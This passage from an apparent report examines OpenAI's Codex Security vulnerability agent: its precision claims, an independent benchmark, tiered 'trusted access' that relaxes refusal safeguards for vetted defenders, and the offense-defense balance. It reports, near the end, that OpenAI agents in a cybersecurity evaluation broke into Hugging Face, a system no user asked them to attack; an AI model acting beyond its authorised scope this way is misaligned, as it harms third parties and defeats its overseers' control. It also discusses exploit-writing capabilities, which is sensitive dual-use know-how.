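The second figure is almost certainly a share of all findings, and the third a share of only the reproduced ones. That would explain how agents could reproduce only a fifth of the findings while fewer than 1% were false. If agents reproduced 195 of 1,000 findings and 0.81% of those 195 were false, that would be one or two false findings and about 193 real flaws. (A finding can be reproducible and still false, for instance because the behaviour is intended.) The 0.81% doesn't cover the other 805 findings.

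Some of those 805 are false alarms, and others may be real flaws in services that the agents could not get running. OpenAI says that missing dependencies and configuration differences delayed its testing, and that it had to fix these before it could tell whether a failed attempt was evidence against the finding or only a problem with the test setup. The precision of the original 1,000 findings could therefore be anything from about 19% upwards.

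This reading is an inference, since OpenAI gives no counts, even in its companion guide, the *Defense Factory playbook*. But it is consistent with OpenAI's rule that a vulnerability counts as validated only when there is evidence that it was reproduced. It is also unclear whether the agents removed the duplicates before the 19.5% was calculated.

An error rate below 1% is very good, and it is decent evidence that the validation stage works when the agent can run the software. But the rate applies only to findings that passed that stage. Customers who can't give the agent a working copy of their system will mostly receive unvalidated findings.

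The sprint's follow-up checks also found that some patches had been added to the code but had not reached all of OpenAI's running systems. A count based on code alone, as the 500,000 may be, would wrongly include those flaws as fixed.

### An independent test

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 265 real code changes. Nearly all had introduced a vulnerability into one of nine large open-source projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and curl, and a few were failed attempts to fix a vulnerability. The researchers paired each change with a version that included the later repair.

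Most pairs were validated by running the same proof of concept three times. It had to fail on the code before the change, work after it, and fail again after the repair. Of the 265 cases, 217 passed mechanical checks of this sort, and people settled the other 48.

Each agent received the change, its commit message and the rest of the repository, with no description of the flaw, no later history and no web access. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 judged the reports and gave credit only to those that explained the actual cause. In one curl case, a nine-line change left a pointer to memory that the program later freed. All eight models reported a problem in the right file, but four reported a memory leak, which is a different bug. A looser benchmark would have counted those reports as successes.

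Eight models reviewed the changes in general-purpose coding tools. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, also did the job inside the Codex Security plugin:

| Agent | Recall | Findings per flawed change | Estimated cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 3.1 | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 3.1 | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 3.6 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 2.6 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 2.2 | $0.83 |
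| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 1.6 | $0.02 |
| Codex Security with GPT-5.6 sol | 47.5% | 1.2 | $3.74 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 2.2 | $3.33 |

Codex Security, a specialised security product, found 126 of the 265 flaws. The same model found 148 without it, at about a fifth of the cost.

Most of the difference comes from cases where Codex Security reported nothing at all. These account for 21 of the 31 flaws that direct review found and Codex Security missed. Codex Security found nine that direct review missed. Reporting less did have a benefit, because a developer would read about 2.5 findings for each target flaw found with Codex Security, compared with about 3 with direct review. OpenAI had worked to cut false positives during the beta, which would be expected to make the agent report less.

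By contrast, Anthropic's security tool, the Defending Code reference harness, raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 pairs it completed. But it also increased the number of findings per change from 2.5 to 8.4 and cost about ten times as much.

Codex Security did worst on the kinds of flaw that are hardest to find by matching patterns. It found 61% of the memory errors but only 34% of the logic errors. Direct review with the same model found 43% of the logic errors. This is the more disappointing part of the result, because OpenAI relies heavily on logic errors in its argument against starting from static analysis.

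The agent's recall scores of 92% and 47.5% can't be compared directly, because the two tests used different models and different flaws, and the second covered single changes to large systems written in C, C++ and Rust. The Illinois results show how much the choice of flaws matters. GPT-5.6 sol, reviewing directly, found at least 90% of the flaws that nearly every other model found, but between 10% and 19% of those that only one to three others found. A benchmark made mostly of easy flaws could produce a score like OpenAI's 92%.

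The test also left out much of what OpenAI credits for the agent's performance. Yang and colleagues ran Codex Security as a static scan of a single change, turned off its ability to delegate work to other agents, and ruled out long builds and tests, so it had little chance to validate its findings by running code. Full validation might not have raised recall, since it mainly removes false positives, but an agent that could test doubtful cases might have reported some that it left out. Each agent also ran only once per change, so the test did not include Codex Security's deeper, repeated scans.

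The test also didn't measure precision on ordinary changes, as Yang and colleagues point out. Every flawed change contained a known vulnerability, and a report about something else might have been a false alarm or a real flaw missing from the answer key. Results on the repaired versions don't establish precision either. The judge never gave credit for reporting the original flaw in those versions, but its rules required the flaw to be present in the code, so an agent that wrongly reported it would have received the same verdict as one that didn't.

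To measure precision, someone would have to run Codex Security on a sample of ordinary commits and have engineers judge every report. No one outside OpenAI seems to have published such a test. Patch the Planet is not a substitute, because its engineers filter the findings before maintainers see them. OpenAI is in the best position to publish a figure, since its customers already mark findings as fixed or false.

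## Wider release in 2026 and the dispute over who should have such tools

At launch, only a few selected partners could use Aardvark. In 2026, OpenAI opened it to customers on four paid ChatGPT plans and built versions that run on a developer's own machine. OpenAI kept much tighter control over a separate line of cybersecurity models, which are better at writing exploits and refuse requests less often.

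### From private beta to paid scans

| Date | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2025 | Private beta of Aardvark | Selected partners |
| March 6, 2026 | Research preview, under the name Codex Security | ChatGPT Pro, Enterprise, Business and Edu customers |
| June 22, 2026 | Updated plugin | Developers working in Codex |
| July 2026 | Command-line tool | Anyone could read the code, but only approved customers could scan |
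| September 2026 | Expanded continuous scanning in the cloud | Customers with code on GitHub |

The March release came with a month of free use. By May, OpenAI had also released the plugin, which runs scans and stores findings locally, inside Codex. The June update let developers use the plugin to run deep scans, trace how an attacker might reach a flaw, and work through reports from other tools.

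The command-line tool runs scans from a terminal, or automatically when someone proposes a change to the code. OpenAI published the tool's code under an open licence, but the scanner behind it was still a limited beta for approved customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*). In *Introducing the Open-Source Codex Security CLI*, OpenAI tells users to scan only code they own or have permission to assess. A scanner can't easily check for ownership or permission, because anyone can download an open-source project, so approving customers is the more practical control.

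On September 30, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits* that OpenAI had added "always-on" security for GitHub repositories to the cloud version. Aardvark had been reading new commits since its launch, so this was a smaller change than it sounds.

Customers can also ask for a security review of a single pull request. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* warns that findings posted to GitHub are as visible as the pull request itself, so anyone can read them on a public project. That does little harm if the flaw is in code nobody has merged yet, but a comment about a flaw in older code could alert an attacker to it.

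In mid-November 2026, OpenAI still called Codex Security a research preview and offered it on the same four ChatGPT plans as in March. The cloud version had moved to token-based billing, which charges for the amount of text the model processes. Existing customers had to opt in before OpenAI charged them, and scanning paused when a customer's funds ran out. These terms appear to have remained in force in December.

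Yang and colleagues estimated a cost of $3.74 per scan when they tested the plugin. At that price, a company reviewing 2,000 commits a week would pay about $7,500 weekly, though the cloud version works differently and its costs may differ.

### Why a proof of concept helps both sides

Security tools are often dual-use, or useful to attackers as well as defenders. With Codex Security, the problem lies mostly in the validation stage, because the best way to confirm a flaw is to trigger it, and attackers can build an attack from the input that does so.

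How much work remains for the attacker depends on the flaw. If a website shows one customer another customer's invoices, the proof of concept already works as an attack. With a memory error, the proof of concept may only crash the program, and taking control of it is usually much harder.

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives a clear example of the difficulty. OpenAI asked GPT-5.5, its general-purpose model, to write a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The stated purpose was to check that a fix worked. With its default safeguards, the model refused and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks which version of the software is installed. With the safeguards OpenAI applies to vetted defenders, the model built a vulnerable test server and an exploit that worked against it.

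A version check shows that the patch is installed, not that it stops the attack. The defender therefore needs the exploit to test the patch. But an attacker could send the same request, and the model cannot tell from the text which of them sent it.

Research on unknown flaws has the same problem. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model separate from Codex Security, to study V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the model found two unknown vulnerabilities that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective barriers. OpenAI reported them privately to Google, which issued a fix. To judge how serious the flaws were, Google needed to know how they could be combined, and an attacker would have wanted the same explanation.

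### How OpenAI controls access

OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities in its models under its internal Preparedness Framework. The company first applied the "High" rating for cyber capability to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on February 5, 2026, a month before the wider release of Codex Security. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High, but OpenAI wrote in its documentation that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold and was applying the safeguards as a precaution.

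Those safeguards included "trusted access for advanced capabilities", a scheme later known as Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI vets people and organisations that do defensive security work, then loosens the automated filters that block their requests. By May 2026, approved users could get more help finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking patches. The filters still blocked requests for things like stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

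That month OpenAI also began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained the model mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted in the University of Illinois' *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026), thought the model's usefulness for long tasks, such as finding a bug, patching it and interpreting failed tests, mattered more than benchmark gains.

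The full version, released on June 22, was more capable as well. OpenAI published these scores:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known vulnerabilities | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find vulnerabilities in complex software and write proofs of concept | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% |

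By far the largest gain was in writing exploits, the skill most useful to an attacker. Some of that gain may reflect fewer refusals. These scores are now mostly of historical interest, since newer models have overtaken GPT-5.5-Cyber and OpenAI plans to remove the older model from its developer interface on February 1, 2027.

In August 2026, OpenAI divided trusted access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer refusals. Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models, for work such as penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission.

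The difference between the tiers is large. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference to these requests. It is meant for ordinary defensive work, in which many defenders had faced high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

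The rules have also become stricter for newer models. Under OpenAI's terms in late November, Blue customers got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but the usual refusals on the newer Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. They needed Red to get fewer refusals on those models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was delaying Astra because it reached "critical" hacking abilities in safety tests, which may explain the stricter rules. OpenAI has since released Astra.

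An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Individuals can't apply for Red, and an organisation with Red needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to either tier. Customers can't pass their access on to others, but security companies in a separate partner programme can build the models into their own products. OpenAI says it has approved 2,000 organisations.

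Codex Security Cloud includes Blue access, but only inside that product. A customer can't use it to get fewer refusals elsewhere.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No public account seems to link the break-in to Codex Security, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. The incident changed the debate because checking a user's identity does not stop an agent from attacking a system its user never asked it to attack.

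When OpenAI introduced the two tiers the following month, it acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from "misuse or misalignment". It urged customers to run security work in isolated environments without access to the open internet, and to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. These are sensible precautions, but isolation is largely up to the customer. The command-line version of Codex Security also needs some care, because its local scans run with the user's own permissions and don't pause for approval.

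### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

OpenAI argues that defenders have two advantages. They can give an agent direct access to their own code, and they can use the strongest models before attackers get comparable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI calls this head start "the defender's window" and wants as many defenders as possible to use it.

A company with private code does have the first advantage. Its agent can read the source, run the system with the right settings and learn from staff what the code is supposed to protect. An outsider has to work from the finished program or from how a website responds. AI is narrowing this gap, though, because OpenAI's models already help vetted defenders reconstruct how a program works without its source. For open-source software there is hardly any gap, since attackers can read the same code, and the maintainers'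 main advantage is that they can change it.

An old objection to the second advantage is that a defender must find every flaw while an attacker needs only one. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined a version of this problem in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). In their simple model of attacks that exploit software vulnerabilities, the balance shifts towards the attacker at first and the defender later as both sides invest more.

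A small calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same probability *p* of finding any one of them, independently. The defender fixes whatever it finds. The probability that the attacker finds at least one flaw the defender missed is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))²⁰

The attacker succeeds 62% of the time if *p* is 5%, and almost always if *p* is 50%. But if *p* is 99%, the success rate falls to 18%, because so little is left to find. Better tools for everyone could therefore make software less safe before they make it safer.

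A head start helps defenders during the dangerous middle period, but it may not help enough. If the defender finds 90% of the flaws and the attacker finds 50%, the attacker still succeeds about 64% of the time.

The best reply is that the two sides don't search independently. If the attacker uses a weaker model of a similar kind, the defender's model will already have found most of the flaws it finds. The Illinois test gives this some support, since most models caught largely the same flaws. And when an attack needs a chain of flaws, as the V8 attack did, fixing one of them can be enough to stop it.

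#### Slow patches

The calculation assumes that the defender fixes every flaw as soon as it finds it, which is far from true. OpenAI said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. Most of the issues in Trail of Bits' tally were still waiting for a patch. Even OpenAI's internal sprint left some finished patches undeployed, and OpenAI has far more control over its own systems than most software makers have over their customers' computers.

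Faster discovery can add to the backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges. OpenAI was still working with others to report and fix them. Until they are fixed, the list would also be valuable to anyone who stole it.

OpenAI's reply is to automate the later steps as well, so that agents write the patch, test it and confirm that it has reached the running system. Network companies can also block likely attacks while a fix is on its way. But the strongest reply may be to catch flaws before release. If Codex Security stops a bad commit from being merged, users don't have to install a patch for it. This doesn't help with the flaws already in old software, and attackers with new tools will find those first.

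#### Patches that reveal the flaw

A patch can increase the risk to anyone who is slow to install it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong with the old one. David Brumley and colleagues automated much of this process in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), and generated exploits for five Microsoft programs from the patches alone.

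Language models let many more people do this sort of work. OpenAI's React demonstration started with only the public record of the flaw and the developers' announcement of the fix. Google withholds technical details for 30 days after a patch, which gives users some protection, but less than it used to if an agent can recover those details from the patch.

Automatic updates are the best answer for products that have them, such as browsers and phones. A company that runs its own website is in an even better position, because it can install a fix before outsiders see it. Open-source projects have a harder time because their fixes are usually public as soon as a maintainer merges them, often before users have a new version to install.

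#### Models that nobody can restrict

OpenAI's access rules apply only to its own models. An attacker with an open-weight model doesn't have to prove their identity or buy a security key, and no company can watch what the model is doing. OpenAI accepts this, and its argument about a closing window depends on it. It claims that its restrictions give defenders more time.

AI companies disagree about how to use that time. In May 2026, CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* contrasted Anthropic's "tightly restricted" Mythos model with OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which it described as more open but still carefully gated. Tighter limits mean fewer people could misuse the model or lose control of their account, but they also leave most defenders with weaker tools, which wastes some of the head start. OpenAI says such capabilities "should not be concentrated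 in the hands of a few", although its own strongest cyber model is open only to organisations with two separate approvals.
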